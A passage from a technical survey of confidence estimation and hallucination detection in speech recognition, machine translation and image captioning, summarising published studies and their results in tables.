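SR-CEM had the lowest MCE in every row, but softmax had the highest or joint-highest AUROC in the first four. Softmax would therefore be better for flagging doubtful words in these audiobooks. On the transducer, a recogniser of a different design, the larger module also had the higher NCE, at 0.34 against 0.14.

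### Unfamiliar speech

A confidence module can fail on the speech for which users most need it. The volunteers' recordings differ from audiobooks in sound and vocabulary, and the recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 45.8% on them. Modules trained on audiobooks ranked the recognised words by confidence less accurately than softmax did, but modules trained on speech similar to the recordings did better than softmax.

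Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, found a milder version of this problem when they applied an audiobook recogniser to TED talks and telephone calls. The module still ranked words better than softmax on both. But on the talks its NCE was worse than softmax's (0.12 against 0.17), although its ECE was better (3.4% against 6.2%). NCE penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a few of them could explain the disagreement.

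They improved the module without human transcripts of the new speech. The recogniser transcribed the new recordings, and these transcripts served as references for candidates produced from distorted copies of the same audio. The module also received scores from a language model trained on text of the new kind. On the talks, NCE rose to 0.35 and ECE fell to 1.9%. The method depends on reasonably accurate first transcripts, because their mistakes become wrong labels.

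A recogniser with broader training can itself be turned into a confidence model. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) took a copy of Whisper and replaced its last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a single confidence value. The modified copy receives the audio and a finished transcript and scores every word. They trained it on about 1,700 hours of volunteers' recordings and tested it on eight other kinds of speech, including parliamentary debates, dinner-party conversations and three languages besides English.

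Softmax had a higher AUROC than a conventional confidence module on five of the eight unfamiliar datasets, although the paper says the module consistently outperformed it. On Portuguese audiobooks, for instance, softmax reached 0.79 and the module 0.73. The large version of the retrained Whisper was best on all eight, with 0.86 on Portuguese. It also scored a commercial recogniser's transcripts better than that recogniser's own confidence module did, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.86. This requires a second pass through a large model.

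### Confident mistakes in noise

In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) added speech-like noise to 400 English sentences and measured how often Whisper wrote a wrong token with a confidence of at least 0.7. They report the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

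They also trained a small network to find tokens that are probably overconfident and to choose a temperature for each, leaving the other tokens unchanged. The table gives percentages before and after this correction.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Confident wrong tokens, before | Confident wrong tokens, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 0 to 5 dB | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
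| −5 to 0 dB | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| −10 to −5 dB | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| −15 to −10 dB | 12.7 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| −18 to −15 dB | 22.4 | 10.2 | 24.0 | 13.5 |

Calibration was fairly stable down to about −5 dB, although the transcripts were already getting worse. Below that, it deteriorated quickly. In the strongest noise, more than a fifth of all tokens were wrong despite high confidence scores.

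The correction helped most there. Huo and colleagues report that ECE fell from 8.6% to 3.6% over the whole range from −18 to −5 dB, but 3.6% is lower than the ECE in any of the three noise bands that make up this range. Pooling the bands lets overconfidence in one cancel underconfidence in another, so a user whose recordings all have similar noise should expect a larger calibration error. Between −5 and 0 dB, the correction doubled the ECE, which Huo and colleagues call a mild change. It also barely improved the separation of right tokens from wrong ones.

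### Transcripts of silence

Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations before their analysis, so their figures leave out the most extreme kind of confident mistake. Whisper often writes fluent sentences for recordings that contain no speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper large-v3 on 1,810 such clips. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the silent clips, 97.0% of the music clips and 89.9% of the clips with other sounds. If a lone full stop also counts as output, the rate was 100% for all three types.

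Other tests of the same model give different rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% on non-speech audio, reported by Barański and colleagues (2025). Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). The rate depends on the choice of sounds and the definition of a hallucination.

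Hallucinations are much rarer in recordings of people talking, but they can do harm. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues examined more than 13,000 clips from recordings collected for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

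Aparin and colleagues found that a linear classifier could use the activations of Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the sound, to detect audio likely to cause hallucinations. Shifting these activations during transcription reduced the hallucination rate for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small increase in WER on real speech.

Training a recogniser to output nothing when there is no speech can also make it delete speech. One Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, would have ranked first in a test on silence alone, and it wrote words for only 9.3% of Zolkepli's clips of non-speech sounds. But it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated speech.

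Zolkepli therefore collected phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", and generated recordings of a synthetic voice saying them. Training on these recordings and non-speech audio cut the rate of invented text on silence from 61.9% to 2.4% and raised phrase recovery from 69.8% to 82.7%. The best model still wrote words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without voices, chosen because they had made a recogniser fail.

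*Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same conflict in whispered speech, which sounds much like noise. (The title refers to whispering, not to OpenAI's Whisper model.) It adds a small module to a language model that takes sound as input. The module learns to predict the pitch of the voice at each moment and to reconstruct hidden parts of the signal. Whispering has no pitch, so the prediction error measures how unreliable the sound is. The language model then gives less attention to unreliable moments and receives a summary of the signal's overall quality before it starts writing.

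On 1,000 clips of noise, some with faint, heavily masked speech, this model produced text for 4.5%, while four other systems did so for 25.2% to 35.5%. It also had the lowest character error rate on whispered Chinese, 1.31% compared with 1.58% for the next best system, so it did not avoid hallucinations by ignoring whispers. Xu and colleagues credit the quality summary for the low hallucination rate, but they tested each component's contribution only on whispered speech. The final stages of training also included 200 hours of pure noise, which may account for part of the improvement.

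## Quality prediction and hallucination detection in machine translation

Translation lacks the reliable word labels used to train confidence modules for speech recognition. Quality estimation, which predicts a translation's quality without a reference, therefore relies on either human ratings or signals from the translation model.

### Estimators trained on human ratings

A trained estimator takes a source sentence s and a translation t and returns a predicted rating ŷ = f(s, t). Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the human rating y. In the reference-free version of COMET, a multilingual network encodes both sentences and a small network predicts the rating from the encodings. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) presents a newer model that is built on the language model Gemma 3 and can use the source, a reference or both.

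WMT (2025) describes two kinds of human rating. In error span annotation (ESA), people score each segment from 0 to 100. In multidimensional quality metrics (MQM), they mark the errors, and each error subtracts points, usually 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. A translation with one major and two minor errors scores −7, and an untranslated segment scores −25.

A trained estimator can score the output of any translation system because it needs only the source text and its translation, but few language pairs have enough human ratings to train one. *ChrEnTranslate* (2021), which presents a Cherokee–English translation system, trains its estimator on BLEU scores because collecting thousands of ratings was not feasible. The paper also suggests that trained estimators may lose their advantage on unrestricted text without a large amount of rated training data.

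### Signals from inside the translation model

Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested how well a translation model's own signals predict quality without training on ratings. They translated Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs with Transformer models, and professional translators rated the translations from 0 to 100.

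Besides the average log-probability per token and the mean token entropy, they measured how much the log-probabilities vary within a sentence. Two translations from Estonian show why this might help. Their average log-probabilities were almost the same, −0.50 and −0.48, but their ratings were 62 and 1. The bad translation combined very probable function words with improbable content words, and averaging removed this variation.

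They also ran each model 30 times with dropout switched on. One indicator averages the log-probability of the original translation over these runs. Another measures how similar the new translations generated in each run are to one another. For a sentence about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika, translations from the runs mentioned a silver thread, a silver bullet and a carpenter. A final group of indicators measures the entropy of the model's attention to the source words.

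The table gives correlations with the human ratings. Signs are reversed where a high value means high uncertainty. The last two rows are for estimators trained on 7,000 rated translations per language pair.

| Indicator | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability per token | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
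| Mean token entropy | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Variation of log-probabilities | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Log-probability averaged over dropout runs | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Similarity of dropout translations | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Average attention entropy | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Predictor-Estimator (trained) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
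| BERT-BiRNN (trained) | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Averaging over dropout runs improved on the plain log-probability for every language pair. The best dropout indicators beat the stronger trained estimator on Sinhala and Nepali, roughly matched it on Estonian, and did worse on Romanian and Chinese. Attention was a poor indicator, perhaps because a model can spread its attention over several source words and still translate them well.

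The low correlations for German are probably due more to the test data than to the indicators. Half of the German translations had ratings between 81 and 93, which left little difference in quality to predict. For Sinhala, half of the ratings fell between 26 and 78.

Dropout also made the log-probability more sensitive to unfamiliar text. For Estonian, the average without dropout was −0.440 on familiar sentences and −0.445 on the 500 Wikipedia sentences furthest from the training data. With dropout, the averages were −0.592 and −0.685. *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021) combines the two approaches by feeding statistics from dropout runs into a trained estimator.

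### Recent shared tasks

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of WMT's yearly comparison of automatic evaluation systems, including trained estimators and prompted language models. Large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, but baseline metrics that use a reference were better at scoring individual segments.

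Ranking systems is easier than scoring individual segments because averaging over many segments partly cancels out the errors. If an estimator is typically wrong by 20 points on a segment and its errors are independent, its average over 1,000 segments is typically wrong by about 0.6 points. Segment-level results matter more to a translation agency choosing which sentences to check, because it has to rely on individual scores.

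The 2026 WMT task has three parts: marking errors, predicting segment scores and identifying segments without errors. References are optional, so estimators can compete without them. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an entry that prompts OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to score each segment without reasoning first or listing the errors. To save tokens, it scores up to 20 segments per request. Scoring the official test data used 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens.

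*CompactQE* (2026) reports that open language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are highly competitive at ranking translation systems, and that a single request can also produce error labels and corrections. The organisers' findings paper on the 2026 task reaches a similar conclusion, judging by its subtitle, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) lists as "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

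These comparisons provide little evidence about signals from inside the translation model. As Fomicheva and colleagues point out, the usual WMT data come from many systems whose models are not readily available, so researchers cannot compute token probabilities or run dropout. Evidence on newer models comes from separate studies. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, for example, token-probability scores did best in some translation tests and methods that compare sampled outputs did best in others.

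Languages with few ratings remain difficult for external estimators. Lavie and colleagues call robustness across languages a major challenge in all three parts of the 2025 task. Garland and Berger had no rated translations for Northern Sámi and did not speak the language, so they made test data by adding punctuation errors, omissions and stray words to existing text. They acknowledge that this is not equivalent to real data.

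### An estimator that predicts its own error

Suppose an estimator gives two translations a score of 85, but its score is usually off by 3 points for sentences like the first and by 20 for sentences like the second. The agency should check the second translation, but the score alone doesn't tell it so. Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, trained a version of COMET to output both a score ŷ and an estimate ê of that score's error. The training loss is

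(y − ŷ)² + β(|y − ŷ| − ê)²,

where β sets the weight of the error estimate. The second term adjusts only ê, so the model cannot reduce it by changing the quality score. The table compares this model, called Instant Confidence, with earlier methods on WMT data from 2023.

| Method | Relative computation | Correlation of score with human rating | Correlation of predicted with actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
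| Ordinary COMET | 1 | 0.327 | – |
| Instant Confidence, β = 0.7 | 1 | 0.326 | 0.228 |
| Separate model that predicts the error | 2 | 0.327 | 0.216 |
| 100 dropout runs | 100 | 0.281 | 0.333 |
| 100 dropout runs for the error only | 100 | 0.327 | 0.134 |

Instant Confidence adds almost no computation and leaves the quality scores about as good as before. Dropout predicts errors better but makes the scores worse. Taking the score from a run without dropout doesn't solve this, because the spread of the dropout runs is a poor predictor of that score's error.

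A correlation of 0.228 is weak, so the error estimates are unreliable for most individual scores. They are more useful at the extremes. In the lowest-confidence group, the scores were wrong by more than 20 points on average. An error estimate can also be used to build an interval around the score.

Early-Exit COMET uses error estimates to save computation. After each of its 24 layers, it produces a score and estimates how far that score is from the one the last layer would give. It stops when the estimated difference is small enough. Using half the computation lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.309 to 0.292. Ordinary COMET reaches 0.327, so training the model to give scores at every layer had already lowered the correlation about as much as stopping early did. The stopping rule also cannot detect the model's scoring mistakes, because it only predicts whether later layers would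 agree.

### Stopping the search for better translations

Many translation systems generate a pool of candidates and use an estimator to choose one. Zouhar and colleagues reduced the computation needed for this reranking by running further layers of the estimator only for promising candidates. At each step, their method adds an uncertainty margin to each candidate's current score and computes one more layer for the candidate with the highest total. A candidate with a score of 78 and a margin of 6 is chosen before one with a score of 80 and a margin of 2.

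They tested the method on pools of 200 candidates. When beam search produced the pool, the method found the highest-scoring candidate for 78% of sentences using 55% of the full computation. Fully scoring a random subset with the same amount of computation found it for 55%. The chosen translations scored 80.11 on average, compared with 80.21 for full scoring. On randomly sampled candidates, however, the method did slightly worse than a random subset when it used 15% or 25% of the computation. All these scores come from the estimator, so they measure how well the method reproduces the estimator's choices, not how good people would find the translations.

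The system still has to generate all 200 candidates, which can take more computation than scoring them when a large language model does the translating. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore stops generating candidates once new ones no longer improve the best score. Its method, QUIT, generates eight candidates at a time and records the best score so far. After every w batches, it compares the highest and lowest of these scores and stops if they differ by at most 0.001.

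Suppose w is 4 and the best scores after the first four batches are 0.810, 0.830, 0.834 and 0.834. The range is 0.024, so generation continues. If the next four are 0.8340, 0.8342, 0.8342 and 0.8345, the range is 0.0005, and the system stops after 64 candidates instead of the maximum of 512.

The table shows results for w = 8 on WMT's 2024 test data. The systems reranked candidates with either minimum Bayes risk (MBR), which favours candidates similar to the others, or a quality estimator (QE). xCOMET is a trained metric, and GEMBA is a language-model judge. Higher values are better for both.

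| Translation model | Reranker | Speed-up | Reranker's score, full and early | xCOMET, full and early | GEMBA, full and early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | MBR | 1.74 | 0.836, 0.834 | 0.752, 0.750 | −7.82, −7.87 |
| Qwen3 | QE | 3.64 | 0.822, 0.813 | 0.759, 0.752 | −7.91, −7.92 |
| TranslateGemma | MBR | 2.66 | 0.857, 0.857 | 0.852, 0.851 | −3.14, −3.16 |
| TranslateGemma | QE | 4.01 | 0.838, 0.833 | 0.857, 0.855 | −3.12, −3.01 |
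| Hy-MT2 | MBR | 2.66 | 0.873, 0.873 | 0.887, 0.887 | −1.79, −1.79 |
| Hy-MT2 | QE | 4.12 | 0.837, 0.832 | 0.880, 0.882 | −2.37, −2.06 |

Two earlier methods that speed up only the MBR scoring made the whole process at most 5% faster, because generation took most of the time. A smaller w saves more time but can lower quality. With w = 4, QE reranking for Qwen3 was 8.16 times as fast, but its xCOMET score fell from 0.759 to 0.746.

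In QE reranking, stopping early always lowered the estimator's own score, but GEMBA scores improved for two of the three models and overlap with the reference improved for all three. A likely explanation is that a larger pool contains more candidates that the estimator overrates, and choosing the highest score favours them. The WMT organisers distrust automatic rankings of systems that rerank because of the same bias. A stable score also doesn't guarantee a good translation, since all the candidates may share a mistake.

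### How researchers built a test set of hallucinations

Hallucinations in translation are rare but can be severe. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) uses the term only for translations detached from the source, so a wrong name or date doesn't count. It distinguishes translations that repeat words or phrases, those that keep a little of the source, and those unrelated to it. In an example of the last kind, a German sentence about moving into a room and admiring the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

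Earlier studies often made hallucinations more common by damaging the input or using unfamiliar text. Guerreiro and colleagues looked for hallucinations that occur on ordinary sentences. They trained a German-to-English Transformer on two thirds of a news translation dataset and had it translate 1.3 million clean sentences from the remaining third. For each detection method, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 from roughly the worst 5,000.

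Professional translators then annotated the resulting 3,415 translations. Although the detectors had flagged them as suspicious, 60% were correct. Only 294 were hallucinations, and the other 1,073 had less severe errors. A hallucination that every detector missed was unlikely to be in this set, so we can use the results to compare the detectors but not to estimate what share of all hallucinations each would find.

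### Log-probability against external detectors

The average log-probability per token was the best detector that worked without a reference, and it performed about as well as COMET, which uses one. COMET-QE, the reference-free version, found fewer than half as many hallucinations as simple uncertainty scores did. It was good at finding repeated phrases and less severe errors, but it missed almost all translations unrelated to the source. When Guerreiro and colleagues kept only translations that both COMET-QE and the log-probability flagged, they lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that the log-probability had found. They suggest that quality estimators miss hallucinations because the rated data they are trained on contains too few very bad translations.

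Methods designed to detect hallucinations also did poorly. A rule for detecting repeated phrases raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 translations that contained them. Strong attention to the end-of-sentence token, which many researchers had considered a sign of hallucination, mostly occurred in correct translations.

COMET-QE was still useful for repairing translations. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with low log-probability, used dropout to generate ten alternatives to each, and selected one with COMET-QE. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell to a third. Selecting by COMET-QE worked better than selecting by log-probability, perhaps because many of the alternatives were ordinary translations of the kind COMET-QE had learned to rate.

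Translations unrelated to the source were the hardest to repair. Many contained long phrases that were frequent in the training data, though only 4 of 44 were exact copies of training sentences. If a model has learned such a phrase too well, it may produce the phrase even with dropout applied, and may assign it a probability high enough to escape detection. The ensemble that confidently copied French input had a similar fault.

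*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) uses a different internal signal, the relative contributions of individual tokens to the output. On annotated English–Chinese and German–English translations, its detector outperformed classifiers based on quality estimation.

It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models, since the test set came from one small Transformer. The closest recent evidence, a 2026 study by Marashian and colleagues, concerns ordinary errors. In that study, a confidence score based on token entropy found few of the wrong tokens in translations by Llama 3 and Aya 23. Such scores may perform differently on hallucinations, because COMET-QE's results show that a method can be good at one task and bad at the other. For the same reason, a newer estimator that correlates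 well with ordinary quality ratings may still miss a fluent translation that is unrelated to the source.

### Finding the source words responsible

A score for a whole translation doesn't show which source words were translated badly. If the system marked the verb in "Das Schiff läuft um neun aus" as badly translated, a German speaker who cannot read English could change the sentence to "Das Schiff fährt um neun ab". Niehues and Pham (2019), in *Modeling Confidence in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, developed confidence scores for source words to make this kind of rephrasing possible.

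Token probabilities apply to the translated words, so the system has to link those words to the source words before it can score the source. Niehues and Pham compared GIZA, a standard alignment tool, with a small network that learns the links from the translation model's internal states. When several translated words link to one source word, the source word gets the lowest of their confidence scores.

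They also measured how unfamiliar each word was to the model. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the model's internal states from the training data. It reconstructs unusual states less accurately than typical ones, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar word. To combine this signal with probability, they replaced the internal state with its reconstruction and recomputed the probability of the translated word.

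For the test, annotators marked the mistranslated source words in 1,177 German–English sentence pairs. The table gives the percentage of these words that a user would find by checking the 10% or 20% of source words with the lowest confidence. Checking words at random would find 10% and 20% of the mistranslated words.

| Confidence score | Link to source words | Errors found in 10% of words | Errors found in 20% of words |
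|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | GIZA | 28.9 | 39.9 |
| Token probability | Learned | 33.4 | 46.3 |
| Reconstruction error of source states | Not needed | 28.8 | 49.6 |
| Reconstruction error of output states | Learned | 33.9 | 53.3 |
| Probability from reconstructed output states | Learned | 35.6 | 52.6 |

The learned links and the measure of unfamiliarity both helped, but the scores were still too imprecise to mark words without many mistakes. The highest F1 score was 0.27, even with the threshold that worked best on the test data.

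When whole sentences were ranked by their lowest token probability, about seven in ten of the lowest-ranked 10% contained an error, compared with 40% of all sentences. This group included 17.7% of the faulty sentences; the maximum possible was 25%, because there were four times as many faulty sentences as places in the group.

Niehues and Pham also ran a speech recognition experiment that shows the weakness of using a model's own probabilities to detect its errors. Recognisers with 4, 8, 12 and 24 layers scored one another's transcripts of telephone conversations. The 24-layer recogniser was the most accurate, but the 10% of its words to which it gave the lowest probabilities contained only 32.0% of its errors. The 10% to which the less accurate 12-layer recogniser gave the lowest probabilities contained 34.7%, presumably because that model did not make all the same mistakes. When the 24-layer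 recogniser computed its probabilities from reconstructed states, its share rose to 37.4%.

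## Uncertainty and hallucinated objects in image captioning

Unlike a translation, which has to convey everything in its source sentence, a caption can leave out most of a photograph. For a photograph of a harbour, "A white ship leaves the harbour" and "Gulls circle over two fishing boats" may both be correct. A captioner can therefore divide its probability among many nouns even if it has recognised every object in view.

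Captioning errors can come from vision or from habits of language. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) cites 2018 work by Rohrbach and colleagues that found both causes. A captioner might mistake a pier for a ship, or it might put a vase of flowers on a table because vases usually stand on tables in its training captions. A model can assign very high confidence to errors of the second kind. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) tested vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. Its yes-or-no questions mentioned things and asked about settings that often go with them. The correct answer was "no" for half of the questions, but the models answered "yes" 81% of the time and were right only 35% of the time.

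### Counting invented objects

An object hallucination is a mention of an object that is not in the image. The usual measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, give its two forms:

CHAIR_i = invented objects / objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object / captions

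If four captions mention 20 objects and one of the captions contains two invented ones, CHAIR_i is 10% and CHAIR_s is 25%. CHAIR_s also depends on caption length. If each mentioned object independently has a 5% chance of being invented, about 10% of captions that mention two objects will contain an invented one, compared with about 34% of captions that mention eight.

Researchers usually compute CHAIR on MS COCO, a collection of photographs with human captions and labels for a fixed list of object types. A program searches the generated caption for these objects and their synonyms, so it misses wrong colours, wrong verbs and objects outside the list. The labels also omit some visible objects. Petryk and colleagues show photographs with an unlabelled table, where a caption that correctly mentions the table gets a worse score.

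A caption that names no objects gets a perfect CHAIR score, so researchers also report a quality measure such as CIDEr, which compares the caption with several human-written references. CIDEr is a poor substitute for CHAIR because a caption can share most of its words with the references and still name an object that isn't in the image.

### Entropy and wrong words

Xiao and Wang trained four captioners on MS COCO and grouped the object words in the generated captions by the entropy of the model's predictive distribution at each word. The share of invented objects rose with entropy for all four models. They also judged by hand whether the verbs in 400 captions per model fitted the image.

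The table shows the percentage of wrong verbs at three levels of entropy. The last two columns show the correlations between hallucination and each type of uncertainty, knowledge and data, which Xiao and Wang separated with ensembles. FC gives its decoder a summary of the image once, at the start. Att2In attends to the image at each word, and BUTD attends to detected objects and regions.

| Captioner | Wrong verbs, entropy up to 0.8 | Wrong verbs, entropy 2.4 to 3.2 | Wrong verbs, entropy above 4.0 | Correlation, knowledge | Correlation, data |
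|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.00 | 12.86 | 31.03 | 0.313 | 0.299 |
| Att2In | 0.00 | 6.58 | 22.03 | 0.360 | 0.268 |
| BUTD | 0.00 | 12.77 | 25.53 | 0.334 | 0.228 |
| Transformer | 2.99 | 8.82 | 43.75 | 0.269 | 0.131 |

The Transformer had the most incorrect verbs at high entropy, although it invented the fewest objects overall. Each percentage is based on few verbs, because the 400 captions were divided among six entropy levels. Most verbs were correct even in the highest-entropy group, so flagging every verb in that group would mostly produce false alarms.

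The correlations are weak, partly because entropy does not distinguish between suitable and unsuitable words. A captioner that divides its probability equally among "ship", "crane", "gull" and "lighthouse" has the same entropy whether all four are in the photograph or only the ship is. The same problem arises in translation when a sentence has several equally good translations.

Knowledge uncertainty had the higher correlation for every captioner. This makes sense because, as in translation, models trained on the same data should disagree little when there are several good words to choose from.

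*B-SCST* (Bujimalla, Subedar and Tickoo, 2020) had earlier estimated a captioner's uncertainty by running it several times with dropout switched on. Captions with lower uncertainty tended to score higher on a variant of CIDEr, whereas the ordinary softmax probability was high for both good and bad captions. However, the paper's estimate of knowledge uncertainty compares the runs position by position, even after the captions have diverged. If one run produces "A white ship" and another "A ship leaves", the estimate counts this as disagreement at the second word, although both may describe the photograph correctly.

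### Penalising uncertainty during the search

Xiao and Wang also used uncertainty to change which caption the system produces. Their version of beam search ranks partial captions by

log P(y | x) − λ u(y | x),

where u is the caption's accumulated uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a caption that mentions a table has a log-probability of −4.0 and an uncertainty of 0.10, and one without the table has −5.0 and 0.04. Ordinary beam search prefers the first. With λ = 20, the scores are −6.0 and −5.8, so the second wins. In one of the paper's examples, λ = 20 removed an invented table from under a vase and added that the flowers were white. With λ = 80, the caption said only that there was a vase with flowers in it.

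The table shows results for BUTD, with uncertainty estimated from five models. The two kinds of uncertainty need different values of λ because they differ in size.

| Penalty on | λ | Objects mentioned | Invented objects (%) | Generic captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7,328 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Knowledge uncertainty | 20 | 7,078 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Knowledge uncertainty | 40 | 6,912 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
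| Knowledge uncertainty | 80 | 6,493 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Data uncertainty | 1.0 | 6,800 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Data uncertainty | 4.0 | 4,349 | 4.1 | 28.4 |

Both penalties removed more correct objects than invented ones. Based on these figures, penalising knowledge uncertainty with λ = 40 removed about 110 invented mentions and 300 correct ones. Penalising data uncertainty with λ = 4.0 reached a similar rate of invention but removed about 2,750 correct mentions. More than a quarter of the captions produced with this penalty were generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". Penalising data uncertainty makes the captioner less likely to describe anything that can be worded in more than one way.

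CIDEr fell as the penalty grew for all four captioners, though it stayed higher when the penalty applied to knowledge uncertainty. A stronger penalty may not make the output more accurate either. When Xiao and Wang applied the method to generating sentences from tables of facts, human evaluators judged 79% of the sentences faithful without a penalty, 84% with λ = 10 and 80% with λ = 20. These differences could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 100 sentences, but the share of fluent sentences fell from 92% to 73%.

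### Checking the object words in finished captions

Petryk and colleagues let beam search finish and then check only the object words, so they need no ensemble. Their program goes through 25 candidate captions from most to least probable and outputs the first in which every MS COCO object reaches a confidence threshold. If no caption qualifies, it outputs the most probable one. They set the threshold so that at least 99% of the objects accepted on held-out images were correct.

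They compared two kinds of confidence. The first is the softmax probability of the object word, or the lowest token probability if the word has several tokens. The second comes from a small Transformer that takes the image features and the whole caption as input, so it can use later words as evidence about earlier ones.

To train this estimator, they gave the captioner the beginning of a human caption, such as "a dog", and had it predict the next word. The prediction counted as correct if any human caption with the same beginning continued with that word. If the human captions continue with "sleeping", "asleep" or "laying", both "standing" and "resting" count as wrong, even though "resting" may be true.

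The table lists CHAIR_i in percent for three sizes of OFA, an open vision-language model, and CIDEr for the largest. In the last row, the captioner was trained on the data otherwise reserved for the estimator.

| Method | CHAIR_i, large | CHAIR_i, base | CHAIR_i, tiny | CIDEr, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable caption | 1.78 | 2.39 | 7.23 | 144.4 |
| Softmax confidence | 1.24 | 1.75 | 6.86 | 140.7 |
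| Learned confidence | 1.17 | 1.48 | 6.43 | 141.8 |
| Captioner with more training data | 1.38 | 1.89 | 6.83 | 153.3 |

Plain softmax confidence achieved almost nine tenths of learned confidence's reduction in hallucinated objects for the large model, but less than half for the smallest. Using the extra data to train the large captioner reduced hallucinated objects less than either kind of confidence did, but improved CIDEr. On the test images used in earlier studies, learned confidence cut the large model's CHAIR_i from 2.0% to 1.4%.

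Learned confidence changed the caption for about a quarter of the images. Only 6.8% of the original captions in this group contained an invented object, so most of the changes were unnecessary by this measure. Some replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "car" with "vehicle". Others removed the mention of a table that was visible but missing from the labels, which improves the CHAIR score.

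### Matching captions to images

Token confidence can also be used to check whether an existing caption fits an image. Petryk and colleagues compared token confidence with OFA's matching score, which rates the caption as a whole. One of their tests, Winoground, has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one example, the first caption describes a mug in grass and the second describes grass in a mug.

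The image score is the share of examples in which the right image scores higher for both captions. It rose from 10.25% with the matching score to 27.00% with the average softmax probability of the caption's tokens. But guessing would give 25%, and the standard error with 400 examples is about 2.2 points, so 27.00% is not clearly better than chance. The text score, which tests the choice of caption for each image, fell from 30.75% to 29.25%. People score almost 90% on both.

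The matching score could fall below chance because a method that prefers the same image for both captions fails the whole example. A method can easily have this preference if one image makes all captions more probable.

Token confidence did better when the test concerned a single word. On about 6,500 captions from a test of verb understanding, the large OFA model had to distinguish the right image from one that differed in a single part of the scene. The verb's softmax probability identified the right image 89.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the matching score. Averaging confidence over a whole caption may hide evidence from a single word, as it hid the wrong departure time in a translation.

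### Finding wrong words in longer descriptions

Newer vision-language models often write whole paragraphs about an image, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. To train a detector for these mistakes, Park and colleagues built HalLoc, a dataset of about 155,000 texts with labels for individual tokens. They used GPT-4 to plant wrong objects, attributes, relationships and settings in mostly correct texts. People who checked a sample found that 91% of the planted errors were in fact false.

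Their detector uses VisualBERT, a network that processes text and images together, to estimate the probability that each token is wrong. The table compares its F1 score with that of token log-probabilities from the vision-language model LLaVA. The first column gives the estimated F1 score for flagging every word.

| Type of text | Flag every word | Log-probability | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
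| Short answers | about 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Single sentences | about 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Captions | about 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

The tie on short answers is not evidence for log-probability, because about 91% of the words in those answers are wrong and flagging everything does equally well. Captions average 58 words, of which about 5% are wrong, and log-probability did only slightly better on them than flagging everything.

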